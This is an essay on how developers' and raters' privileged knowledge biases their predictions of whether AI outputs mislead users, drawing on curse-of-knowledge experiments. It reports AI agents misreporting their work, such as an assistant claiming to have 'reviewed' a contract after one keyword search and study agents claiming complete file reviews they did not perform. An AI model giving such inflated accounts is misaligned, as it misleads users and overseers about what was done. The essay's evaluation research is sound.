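# How developer knowledge biases judgments of whether model outputs mislead users

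## What "misleading" means and who judges it

An AI model's output misleads a person when it leaves them with a false belief. AI companies and researchers try to find out how often this happens and which outputs cause it. Almost all of them know something an ordinary user does not, such as the right answer to the user's question or hidden instructions the company gave the model. This knowledge can make it harder to predict what users will think, because informed people tend to overestimate what uninformed people know or notice. Psychologists and economists call this tendency the curse of knowledge. If it also affects AI evaluation, then some judgments about what misleads users are wrong, and adding more evaluators with the same knowledge will not average out the error.

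A *naive recipient* is a person who sees only what an ordinary user would see and knows nothing about how the output was produced. An *informed evaluator* is a developer, rater, tester or reviewer who knows something relevant that the recipient does not.

In an invented example, a user uploads a 40-page contract and asks whether it contains a termination fee. The assistant searches the text for "termination fee", gets no hits, and answers, "I reviewed the contract and found no termination fee." The contract does have such a fee, but calls it an "early exit charge". The user has only the answer, while the developer also has the tool log, a record of every search and file operation the assistant ran, and so knows that "reviewed" meant a single keyword search.

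Two evaluators could agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree about whether it is misleading, because the word covers four separate questions that each need their own evidence: whether a statement is false, whether the model intended to deceive, what a recipient will infer, and whether the inference does harm.

### Falsehood and intent

The contract answer is hard to call false if read literally. The assistant did find no termination fee, since it searched for one and nothing came up. Whether it "reviewed" the contract depends on how thorough a review has to be, and one could argue, at a stretch, that a single search counts as a review, though a very poor one. If the assistant had written "the contract contains no termination fee", the statement would have been plainly false, but the user might well have ended up with the same belief.

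*Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic analysis of communication between a sender and a receiver, points out that a false message does not deceive a receiver who expects its bias and corrects for it, and that correcting for a bias that isn't there can leave a receiver deceived by a true message. For example, an apartment hunter who knows that agents round up floor areas will mark every figure down, and will underestimate the size of the one apartment whose agent measured it properly.

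Model developers' own rules recognize that true statements can mislead. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature among the ways of creating a false impression. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (2025), counts it as lying by omission when the assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also lets the assistant invent government statistics for a user who wants them for a satirical article. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing model outputs, provides a typical example of a true but evasive answer. In a scenario about promoting a college with low enrollment and no elite partnerships, the response leaves out the lack of partnerships and dwells on mentorship.

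Whether an output is misleading is a separate question from whether the model produced it in order to create a false belief. On the standard philosophical view, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out, deceiving someone requires both causing a false belief and intending to cause it, so a speaker who misleads by accident has not deceived. A misleading output also doesn't prove intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a system controlled by two coin flips. One determines whether the system will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is "will trade, will not admit", which looks exactly like a cover-up. But the flips are independent, and nothing in the mechanism selects the denial for its effect on anybody.

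Better evidence comes from changing the situation and seeing how the behavior changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once outside. The dog may have some idea of what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner, the second explanation looks more likely. Models add further complications, since a model that lies in a made-up scenario may be treating it as fiction and writing its part.

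In the contract case, the log doesn't show why the answer contains the word "reviewed". The training data may have been full of professional prose in which people review things and find nothing, training may have rewarded answers that sounded finished, or the model may have done something closer to lying. A developer who wanted to know could rerun the request many times, with half of the simulated users saying they can see the tool log. If the model wrote "searched for the phrase" instead of "reviewed" for those users, its wording would depend on what the user can check, which would be some evidence of intent. Anthropic's rule is about *trying* to create false impressions, so on a strict reading the contract answer can be judged to break it only with such evidence, even though the user doesn't know about the fee in either case.

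### Inference and harm

OpenAI also asks its assistant to be forthright about actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Searching a 40-page contract for only one phrase surely qualifies. But this standard depends on what users expect, and the model's internals don't determine that.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners infer more from a sentence than it literally says. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) retells his example of someone remarking that a mutual friend, who has taken a job at a bank, hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker implies that the friend is the sort of person who might yield to temptation, and Grice called this kind of unstated content an implicature. The contract answer has an implicature too, because a user who asked whether a fee exists will probably conclude that the assistant checked all 40 pages and that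 there is no fee to worry about.

A *misleading effect* is a false belief that recipients form because of an output, whether or not anything in the output is literally false. Its size depends on how recipients respond. The share of users who would come to believe from the contract answer that no fee exists could be 95% or 40%, and it could differ between lawyers and people renting their first apartment. An evaluator can predict that share or measure it, but can't determine it by examining the sentence or the log. Measuring it takes a *recipient test*, in which evaluators show the answer to naive recipients, ask them what they now believe about the contract, and compare them with a control group who saw something else, such as "I searched for the phrase 'termination fee' and got no hits; I have not read the contract." The difference between the two groups is the effect of the wording.

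Researchers run experiments on what people take from AI outputs, though usually with other aims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had participants answer 30 questions with objectively correct answers, discuss each one with an assistant, and then update their answer. It measured how their confidence moved toward or away from the assistant's position. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that participants misread the AI's response in nearly one case in ten. An evaluator who predicts how users will read a response, already knowing which side it takes, has little reason to expect such misreadings.

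Harm depends on what the recipient does next. The false belief does no harm if the user passes the contract to a lawyer who catches the charge, but a user who signs and leaves early has to pay it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. An agent that gets a count wrong may still have done sound work, whereas a false claim that the checks passed can stop people from checking further. Harm also occurs without any false belief, as when a model openly gives a user dangerous instructions that work.

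A close counterpart of the contract case exists in real data. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files, and compared the agents' final reports with the records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review and another 27.5% said nothing about the gap; the researchers label both groups misleading. They make no claim about intent. They measured something close to harm separately, by planting defects in the files before any agent ran:

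| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread, did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread, claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread, admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents in the last row, which admitted the gap, did the worst work, but they gave their readers fair warning that defects might remain.

By these rules, the contract answer would count as misleading. A file counts as opened only if at least one line unique to it reaches the agent, and a search with no hits returns no lines. It is less clear whether the answer "claimed a complete review" or merely failed to mention the gap, because that depends on what recipients take "reviewed" to mean. In the study, an AI judge decides this, and nobody asked users what they believed. In the 80.4% of incomplete runs labeled misleading, the agent's report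 doesn't match the record, but it is an inference that readers were misled. That inference is fairly safe where the agent claimed to have read everything, but weaker where it only failed to mention the gap.

Users' complaints supply some of the missing evidence that users are misled. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 cases in which users described an agent misreporting its own actions. In one case, the user later discovered that one of 15 files had never been updated. These users held false beliefs for a time, but the count leaves out anyone who never discovered the error.

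### What the evaluator knows

The developer in the contract case has two kinds of knowledge that the user lacks. The first is the correct answer, which is that the contract includes the fee under another name. A user who read all 40 pages would know this too. The second is *production knowledge*, meaning knowledge of how the output came about, which the user could not get by reading more carefully.

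Tool logs are one source of developer knowledge. Even professionals who work with agents often don't know everything the agents are doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 73.0% of software practitioners believed they fully understood what their AI assistant was doing, yet one participant said of sub-agents, the helper models that handle parts of a job for an assistant, that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing. Another source is the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working out its answer, which users often do not see in full. If the contract assistant's trace contained the line "a quick search should be enough", an evaluator who had read it would find it hard to interpret the word "reviewed" as a user who hadn't seen the trace would.

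Hidden instructions work in a similar way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its customer-service assistant not to grant refunds, to use empathetic language when turning customers down, and not to reveal the instruction about empathy. Anyone who has read those instructions recognizes the sympathy as scripted, but the customer sees only a sympathetic assistant.

Evaluators may also know what a caveat was supposed to mean. Suppose the contract assistant's designers had it add "based on a search of the document" to warn users that it had not read the whole text. A user may instead read the phrase as describing how thorough the assistant was. Evaluators also usually know the purpose of the test. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues listed every planted defect and the lines needed to spot it. Anyone with that list immediately sees omissions in a clean-looking report that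 a user, receiving it during ordinary work, would have no reason to look for.

Evaluators still need this knowledge for other parts of the judgment. Without the log, they could not tell whether the assistant described its work accurately, and they would have even less evidence about intent. They also need the correct answer to know which beliefs are false. The knowledge causes trouble only when they predict what recipients will infer, because they then have to reason as if they had not seen the log or the answer.

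### Who does the judging

Three groups of people make these judgments as part of their work.

*Deception raters* read model outputs and label each one deceptive or not. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), Asad, Obadinma and colleagues showed student volunteers the prompt, the answer and the reasoning trace, and asked whether the answer would leave a reader with a wrong impression. Other projects use an AI judge, and their definitions of deception differ. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by the false beliefs it produces, while *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it by the deliberate attempt to deceive.

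*PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes *red-teamers* as testing a system for vulnerabilities with adversarial inputs and looking for harmful, biased or otherwise problematic behavior. They then have to decide whether an output counts as a failure. Practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often found that hard, although they were usually judging whether an output was harmful, not whether it would mislead anyone.

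*Internal transparency reviewers* work for the developer and check whether a model gives users an accurate account of what it is and what it has done. Little of their work is made public, but some appears in system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's recent cards include scores for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding traffic.

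## The curse of knowledge: formula, experiments and size

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people predict the beliefs of someone less informed. They began with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out, which is closely related to the curse of knowledge.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel a short account of a real but obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. Some students read only this. Others also read a sentence that named one of the four as the actual outcome, which was false for most of these groups. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been. Students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it 10.8 percentage points more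 likely, on average, than students who were not told an outcome.

Two further experiments changed the question. In one, students who had read an ending had to answer as they would have without it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In the other, students who had read an ending had to answer as students at other universities had, who didn't know the ending. The gap was still 8.7 points, about four fifths of the original effect. This last experiment tests what was later named the curse of knowledge.

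Knowing the ending also changed which facts looked important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this detail 5.8, and students who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Students who had to answer for uninformed people expected them to find the same facts relevant. Similarly, in the earlier contract example, a developer who has seen the log may read "found no termination fee" as a hint that the assistant searched for a phrase, and expect users to notice it too.

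### Two neighboring biases

Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, treat hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge as the same difficulty in setting aside what one knows to take a less informed point of view, whether another person's or one's own from the past. Distinguishing the two is useful in AI evaluation because many evaluators never lacked the knowledge in question. A developer who wrote the hidden instructions, for example, has no earlier, naive reading of the output to remember.

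False consensus is an error in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions or would behave as they do. Unlike the curse of knowledge, it can occur without a gap in knowledge. For example, an engineer who always opens the tool log may assume that most users would too if they could.

Ghrear and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether the curse of knowledge is just another case of people assuming that others are like themselves. If it were, ignorant people should overestimate how many others are ignorant. Children aged three to five judged whether a puppet called Percy knew what was inside various toys. Children who had looked inside the toys overestimated what Percy knew, while those who hadn't looked did not overestimate his ignorance and judged more accurately.

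### The formula

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave the bias a simple mathematical form:

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

X is the quantity people are trying to estimate, such as a company's earnings. I₀ is what uninformed people know, and I₁ is what informed people know, which includes all of I₀ and more. E(X | I₀) is the best estimate of X from I₀, and E(X | I₁) is the best estimate from I₁. The left-hand side is an informed person's prediction of the estimate that uninformed people will give.

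An informed person's prediction of an uninformed person's estimate equals w times the informed estimate plus (1 − w) times the uninformed estimate. The *projection weight*, w, measures how far the informed person's own knowledge pulls the prediction. Someone with a w of 0 sets the extra knowledge aside, as the law of iterated expectations in probability theory requires, while someone with a w of 1 behaves as if everybody knew what they know. Suppose that investors who have read a company's annual report expect earnings of $3.00 a share, and an insider knows that the true figure is $4.00. If the insider predicts that the investors will say $3.30, the insider's w is 0.3.

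Rearranging the formula gives a way of measuring w from data:

w = (prediction − uninformed estimate) / (informed estimate − uninformed estimate)

The error in the prediction is therefore w times the gap between the informed and uninformed estimates, so the same w can produce errors of very different sizes. Suppose an evaluator with a w of 0.4 knows that an answer contains a warning, and full projection would mean predicting that 100% of users will notice it. If 90% of users notice the warning, the evaluator predicts 94%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 10% notice it, the evaluator predicts 46%. The error is largest for warnings that almost everyone misses, which are the cases evaluators most need to catch. This assumes that w is the same for every output, which may not be true.

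### Predicting other people's forecasts

Camerer and colleagues tested the model with real companies. They gave 51 Wharton business students reports on eight little-known firms, with earnings up to 1979, and paid them a dollar for each prediction of 1980 earnings that was within 10% of the actual figure. New groups of students then saw the same reports with the 1980 figure included and estimated the first group's average prediction. They were paid for accurate estimates of that average, so they had good reason to ignore the 1980 figure.

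The students who had seen the companies' actual 1980 earnings could not ignore them. When they estimated what the first group had said, their estimates fell between that group's answers and the actual earnings. Other students did the same task without seeing the 1980 figure, and their estimates did not shift toward it, so the difficulty of guessing what fellow students would say doesn't explain the bias.

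Diamond Shamrock's results, from one of the companies, suggest how the bias might work. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and should matter less the following year. A reader who already knows the $3.66 can see that this remark explains the rise almost to the cent, and is likely to think any careful reader would have used it, even though it is one remark among many to someone who doesn't know the answer.

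Economists had reasons to doubt that such a bias would survive outside a psychology laboratory, where people might try harder for money, learn from their mistakes, or lose out to less biased competitors in a market. The experiment tested all three possibilities. Nineteen MBA students at the University of Chicago estimated the first group's average forecasts for money alone, and 13 more also learned the correct answer after each estimate. The students who got this feedback did no better, but the groups were small and the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. The feedback was also hard to learn from, because true earnings were above the first group's forecast for some companies and below it for others, so a student could not correct the bias just by always guessing lower.

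Trading reduced the bias in two groups of nine Wharton students. They bought and sold assets that paid out the earlier group's average prediction, so they had a reason to notice when others priced an asset differently. After trading, their estimates showed about half as much bias as those of the Chicago students who had worked alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who made slightly more than their share of the bids and trades. Raters who label outputs separately have no equivalent mechanism, because a biased rater's label counts as much as anyone else's.

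### Puzzles and pictures

*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments on whether people would choose to have the harmful information, a question the earnings experiment left open. The tasks are also closer to an evaluator's problem, because participants predicted whether other people would notice or work out something, not what number they would write down.

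In the first experiment, 14 students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle that needed a flash of insight, and six succeeded. The average time was 422 seconds, with each failure counted as the full ten minutes. Another 99 students saw the puzzle and predicted how long a solver would take. Those who didn't know the solution predicted 281 seconds on average, and those who did predicted 216. Both groups greatly underestimated the time, and knowing the solution made the error larger.

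Another 53 students then chose whether to share the earnings of a predictor who knew the solution or of one who didn't. They expected the informed predictors to earn more, and 33 of them (62%) picked one, but the informed predictors earned less, $1.46 on average against $1.77. Neither result is very firm, because 62% of 53 people is hard to distinguish from an even split and the difference in earnings was only marginally significant. The payment rule also complicates the predictions. Predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted but nothing if they went over the solver's real time, so their best guess of that time was not necessarily the answer that would pay best.

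In the second, cleaner experiment, sixty-six business students at Carnegie Mellon watched short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures, with a white flash in between. In one clip, the shadow of a helicopter appeared in only one of the pictures. Such changes are hard to spot but very obvious once somebody points them out. The students predicted what percentage of their uninformed classmates would spot the change, and earned $10 if they came within two percentage points or $5 if they came within five.

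Only 20% of the students who had no hint spotted the change. On average, students without a hint predicted that 30% would spot it, while students whose instructions gave away the change predicted 58%.

If full projection means predicting that 100% of people will see the change, then w is (58 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 0.48, using the true rate of 20% as the uninformed estimate. It is (58 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 0.40, using the uninformed students' guess of 30% instead. The informed students expected 42% of their classmates to miss a change that 80% missed. An evaluator who made the same error about a misleading answer would report roughly half the real number of misled users.

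The 30% figure averages the predictions of two groups. Of the 66 students without a hint, 13 spotted the change unaided, and they predicted that 63% of others would. The 53 who never saw it predicted 22%, which was almost exactly right. As with the children and the puppet, people who didn't know something didn't overestimate how many others wouldn't know it either.

The 63% estimate looks like the same bias, but it is easier to justify. Someone who has no idea how hard a task is, tries it once and succeeds could reasonably put the success rate at about two thirds, the figure given by a standard rule for estimating from very few trials. Those students' own success was some evidence, though not much, that the task was easy, while the students who read the answer in their instructions had no such evidence. An evaluator who finds a flaw in an AI's output without help can therefore still overestimate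 how many users will find it.

The informed students' predictions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so some must have been far closer to the truth than the average of 58%, and others further away. A w of 0.48 therefore describes the group as a whole rather than a fixed trait of each person in it.

For one of the three clips, each student could choose whether to learn the change before predicting. The answer was in a sealed envelope, and opening it meant giving up a 50-cent bonus. Nineteen of the 66 students (29%) opened it. They predicted 55% on average, and none of them earned anything from the prediction. Those who left the envelope shut predicted 35% on average and earned an average of $1.49. The fee itself may have made the information look valuable, since people don't usually expect to pay for something that will hurt them.

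The third experiment tested whether people learn to avoid the informed predictors. In each of six rounds, 59 new students chose between paying 10 cents to receive the same earnings as a randomly drawn informed student from the picture experiment and receiving the same earnings as an uninformed one for free. After each choice they saw the prediction and what it had earned. From the third round on, they also learned how many people had actually spotted the change. The uninformed predictions earned $1.17, compared with $0.30 for the informed ones after the fee.

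| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students choosing an informed predictor | 22% | 37% | 32% | 34% | 27% | 19% |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that feedback reduces the mistake, and the decline over the last four rounds is statistically significant. But the trend over all six rounds is not significant, and the final 19% is barely below the initial 22%. The students in this experiment may have learned whom to rely on, but they made no predictions themselves, so the results give no evidence that feedback improves an informed person's predictions.

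That could still help an organization decide who should predict users' reactions. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which experts on a telephone headset, the people an organization would usually think to ask, were worse than moderately experienced users at predicting how long beginners would take to learn it.

### How large the effect is

The picture task gives a large w, but other tasks give much smaller ones. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated a well-known 2007 experiment. In the experiment's story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges them all, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. She has no reason to think the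 violin is in the red one. In the original study, people who knew it was there gave the red container 34%, and people who knew only that the violin had moved gave it 23%.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven versions with a total of about 3,000 participants. Their combined estimate of the effect of knowledge was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the 0.47 in the original data. They also doubt that the task measures what it is supposed to. In two of the versions, people who knew that the violin was in a *purple* container also rated the red one higher than people who didn't know where it was, which knowledge of the violin's location can't explain. They suggest that the effect may be too small to matter much when people take one another's perspective in everyday life.

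Fischhoff's original findings have a mixed replication record too. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), had 431 participants in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main comparisons, though pooling them all gave a small effect of 0.12. The entry describes the other failure in such similar words that it may be the same project. Chen's and Seda's groups both repeated the experiment in which people reconstruct their own earlier view, so neither result bears directly on predictions about others. Hindsight bias also has support beyond Fischhoff's experiments. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports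 that later studies found it in many experimental and real-world settings, and that researchers have linked it to problems in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and court judgments.

The published averages are enough to work out a rough w for several of these tasks on the same footing, taking full projection to mean that everyone knows the answer (or, for the puzzle, that solving it takes no time):

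| Task and uninformed baseline | Baseline | Informed prediction | Full projection | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, true share who spotted the change | 20% | 58% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Pictures, uninformed people's guess | 30% | 58% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Puzzle, true solving time | 422 s | 216 s | 0 s | 0.49 |
| Puzzle, uninformed people's guess | 281 s | 216 s | 0 s | 0.23 |
| Fischhoff's stories, uninformed people's guess | 25% | 34% | 100% | 0.12 |
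| Violin, original study | 23% | 34% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Violin, largest replication | 17% | 22% | 100% | 0.07 |

The baseline for Fischhoff's stories is 25% because each story had four outcomes whose probabilities added up to 100%.

These numbers depend a good deal on the choice of end point. Even students who believed that an outcome had happened judged that the story had made it only about 36% likely on average. If full projection means attributing that hindsight judgment to everyone else, then w for Fischhoff's stories is about 0.8, not 0.12. The problems with the payment rule also affect the puzzle figures.

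Still, the difference between the picture and violin results is too big to be an artifact of the calculation, and a difference between the tasks may explain it. The violin story states exactly what Vicki saw, so participants can work out what she believes by following the plot. The picture task doesn't show participants how visible the change is to someone who doesn't know where to look. They have to rely on their own impression, which the hint has already altered. If this explanation is right, w should be small when an evaluator can list what the user has seen and deduce the user's belief from it, and large when the evaluator has to judge how noticeable or clear something is.

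### When knowing the answer helps

Knowledge doesn't always make predictions worse. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Hoch and Loewenstein, which found that learning the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict whether others will get it right. For example, someone who is surprised to learn that the Hundred Years' War lasted 116 years can tell from that surprise that many people would get the question wrong.

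Insight problems have the opposite property, because their solutions seem obvious once seen. In *GTIDHNIHS* (an anagram of "hindsight"), Hom and Ciaramitaro found that people who judged anagrams in hindsight underestimated their difficulty, compared with people who had worked on them.

One explanation for the difference is that when an answer comes to mind easily, people wrongly infer that the question is easy. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* describes two experiments in which children learned either familiar or unfamiliar answers to the same factual questions. Only the familiar answers led them to overestimate how many of their peers would know. On this account, a developer who was surprised by the contents of a tool log would be less likely to overestimate what users know than one who found them routine.

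Whether knowledge helps or hurts a prediction also depends on which kind of accuracy matters. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, distinguish two kinds. Calibration is whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, and resolution is whether they separate easy questions from hard ones. An evaluator can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by ranking ten answers correctly from most to least misleading while underestimating how many users each one misleads.

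In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying it. They went through the list three times. By the third round, their own score had risen from 43% to 88%. Their average overestimate of other students' knowledge grew from 9 points to 12, and the correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Both changes were small compared with how much the students had learned.

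In a second experiment, the students saw the answers to only half of the questions. Their overestimates grew from round to round only for those questions. But seeing the answers also made the students better at telling easy questions from hard ones, much as Hoch and Loewenstein's finding would suggest. An AI company that only wants to know which of its model's answers to fix first might therefore lose little by asking informed evaluators. The overestimates would be a bigger problem for a company that wants to publish the percentage of users misled.

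Tullis and Feder also tested whether making people rely less on their own knowledge would improve their estimates. In an experiment with 352 participants, one group answered each question before estimating how others would do, which made their own success or failure hard to overlook. The other group made all their estimates first. As intended, the second group's estimates depended less on what they themselves knew, and their overestimates grew somewhat less with study. But they were no better at telling easy questions from hard ones, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.48 in the two groups.

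According to the researchers, people who stop relying on their own experience have nothing better to rely on. The formula describes the prediction as a blend of two estimates, as if the informed person had a good idea of what uninformed people think but gave it too little weight. People in the trivia experiments seem to have lacked that estimate of what uninformed people think. An evaluator in the same position could try hard to discount the tool log and still not know what users believe.

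## Knowing what a speaker meant, and whether the finding transfers to AI

The participants in the earnings, picture and trivia experiments knew a fact that other people didn't. Evaluators who have read a model's hidden instructions or reasoning trace often also know what the model, or the people who configured it, meant to convey. The psychologist Boaz Keysar used short stories about ambiguous remarks to test how knowing what a speaker meant affects predictions about a listener.

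### The sarcastic remark

*Language Users as Problem Solvers* (Keysar, 1998) retells the best-known story, which dates from 1994. Mark asks his office mate June to recommend a restaurant for a dinner with his parents, and she suggests an Italian place where she has just eaten well. In one version, the food is unimpressive and the service mediocre, and the next morning Mark tells June that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." In the other version, Mark enjoys the dinner and says the same thing. Readers judged whether June would take the remark as sarcastic.

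June doesn't know how the dinner went and hears the same words either way, so readers should have given the same answer for both versions. But they more often expected June to notice sarcasm when they knew that Mark had disliked the meal. *Illusion of Transparency*, a blog essay that retells the study, gives the shares as 59% for readers who knew this and 3% for the others. Keysar called this error the illusory transparency of intention, the belief that a speaker's intention is clear to listeners when it is clear only to those who already know it. The result was the same when Mark left a written note, so readers were not just imagining a sarcastic tone of voice.

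Keysar used a third version of the story to test whether readers had simply lost track of what June knew. In this version the dinner was bad, and Mark called it "marvelous" as a white lie to spare June's feelings. On a scale where higher numbers mean more sarcasm, readers rated how Mark would seem to June at 6.5 when he was being sarcastic, 4.6 when he had enjoyed the dinner, and about 4.4 when he was lying to be kind. Readers who had lost track of June's knowledge would have given high ratings to both stories with a bad dinner. Keysar concluded that readers use their extra information to work out what Mark means, and that his words then seem to carry that meaning for anyone who hears them. A pilot study found the same pattern with the remark "I haven't seen Donald for ages," which can be news or a hint that the speaker would like an invitation to dinner with Donald. Readers tended to expect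 the listener to pick up whichever meaning they knew the speaker intended.

Keysar and Bridget Bly ran a related experiment without any speaker. They taught people the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high", telling some that it meant the future looked promising (its original meaning) and others that it meant the future looked gloomy. Each group thought the meaning it had learned made much more sense than the opposite, and expected an uninformed person to agree. The more people used the idiom with one meaning in mind, the less sense the other made to them.

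The designer of a caveat is in a similar position. After a month of treating "based on a search of the document" as a warning, the contract assistant's designers may think the phrase's meaning is obvious.

### The dispute over the stories

In *Illusory transparency revisited*, Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000) replicated Keysar's result with his original stories, then added control stories that left out the privileged information. Readers of the control stories were just as likely to judge the remarks sarcastic as readers who knew about the bad experience. So people may have expected June to hear sarcasm because "marvelous, just marvelous" sounds sarcastic, whatever they knew about the dinner.

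In another experiment, Gerrig and colleagues gave the characters a reason to hide what they meant, and readers then used the privileged information appropriately. The researchers concluded that this information doesn't mislead readers, who instead assume that characters behave cooperatively and rationally. A cooperative speaker who intends sarcasm wants the listener to notice it. One could go further and argue that Mark knows June, chose his words for her, and is probably a better judge than any reader of what she will notice. If so, his intention is evidence about her reaction, and a reader who uses it is not making a mistake.

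Keysar published a reply in the same issue. Gerrig and colleagues objected in their rejoinder, *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?* (2000), that he had not addressed some of their data. They attributed the large differences in readers' judgments between experiments to demand characteristics, meaning cues in a study that suggest which answer the researcher wants. They also doubted that anyone should build a general theory on characters who communicate so badly.

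Part of Keysar's finding still holds. He had already argued in 1998 that the evidence for the illusion is the difference between the two versions of a story, whatever the absolute numbers are. The control stories leave that difference in place but change the explanation for it. Readers with no information about the dinner are a fair stand-in for June, who has none either. Readers who knew the dinner was bad matched them, which corresponds to a projection weight (the w from the earnings experiments) of about zero. The bias would then lie with the readers who knew the dinner was good and expected June to hear less sarcasm, although she didn't know it was good. Also, when a remark already sounds sarcastic, knowing that it was meant that way can add little.

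*Who Knows What?* (Klin and Weingartner, 2009) more directly challenges the argument that Mark knows his audience. In its stories, a character wrote a message for one person, but somebody else read it. People reading the stories still let inaccessible information affect their judgment of how the message would come across, even though a writer's skill at addressing one person is poor evidence about another.

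Still, June is a fictional character in the sarcasm stories, so nobody can measure what she thinks and work out how wrong the readers were, and no control story can fix that.

### Starting from one's own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed a mechanism for such errors in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* and tested it in five studies, two of which had no speaker. On their account, people start from their own view of a message and adjust it in steps until the result could plausibly be the other person's view. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, they usually end up too close to their own view.

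In the first study, 70 students read 12 stories about a man called Tom and heard a message he had left on an answering machine. In one story, Tom sees a comedian that a friend recommended and tells another friend that the comedian was hilarious. The students knew whether Tom had loved or hated the show. Some judged whether Tom was being sarcastic, and others judged whether the listener would think so, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). Ratings of Tom's intention averaged 0.61 after a bad experience and −0.52 after a good one, while ratings of the listener's interpretation averaged 0.34 and −0.27.

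These averages give another estimate of w. Steve hears the same recording in both versions, so his actual interpretation can't differ between them. The 0.61 gap in how students expected him to interpret it must therefore come from their own knowledge. Their judgments of Tom's intention differed by 1.13. If w is the same for both versions, it is about 0.54 (0.61 divided by 1.13). The students allowed for Steve's ignorance, but only about half as much as they should have.

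The second study varied the time available. Forty-eight students had to answer within three seconds, and 48 others were told to consider each judgment carefully. The table shows how often the students expected the listener to hear sarcasm.

| | Tom had a bad experience | Tom had a good experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seconds to answer | 66% | 28% | 38 points |
| Told to take their time | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

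The five-point gap was not statistically significant, so careful students showed no clear bias. Hurried students took longer to give answers that differed from their own view (1,013 milliseconds against 820), which suggests that moving away from one's own view takes effort. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) mentions a direct replication of the sarcastic-messages experiment that found the bias again.

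Time alone may not be enough to correct the bias. In the fifth study, students who had no deadline, but apparently no special encouragement to think carefully, estimated how many of 100 people would take an e-mail from Tom as sincere. Their estimates averaged 61% when they knew he was being sarcastic and 78% when they knew he was sincere. Other students gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. Their ranges were 59% to 73% for the sarcastic e-mails and 64% to 78% for the sincere ones. Both average single estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the students already knew.

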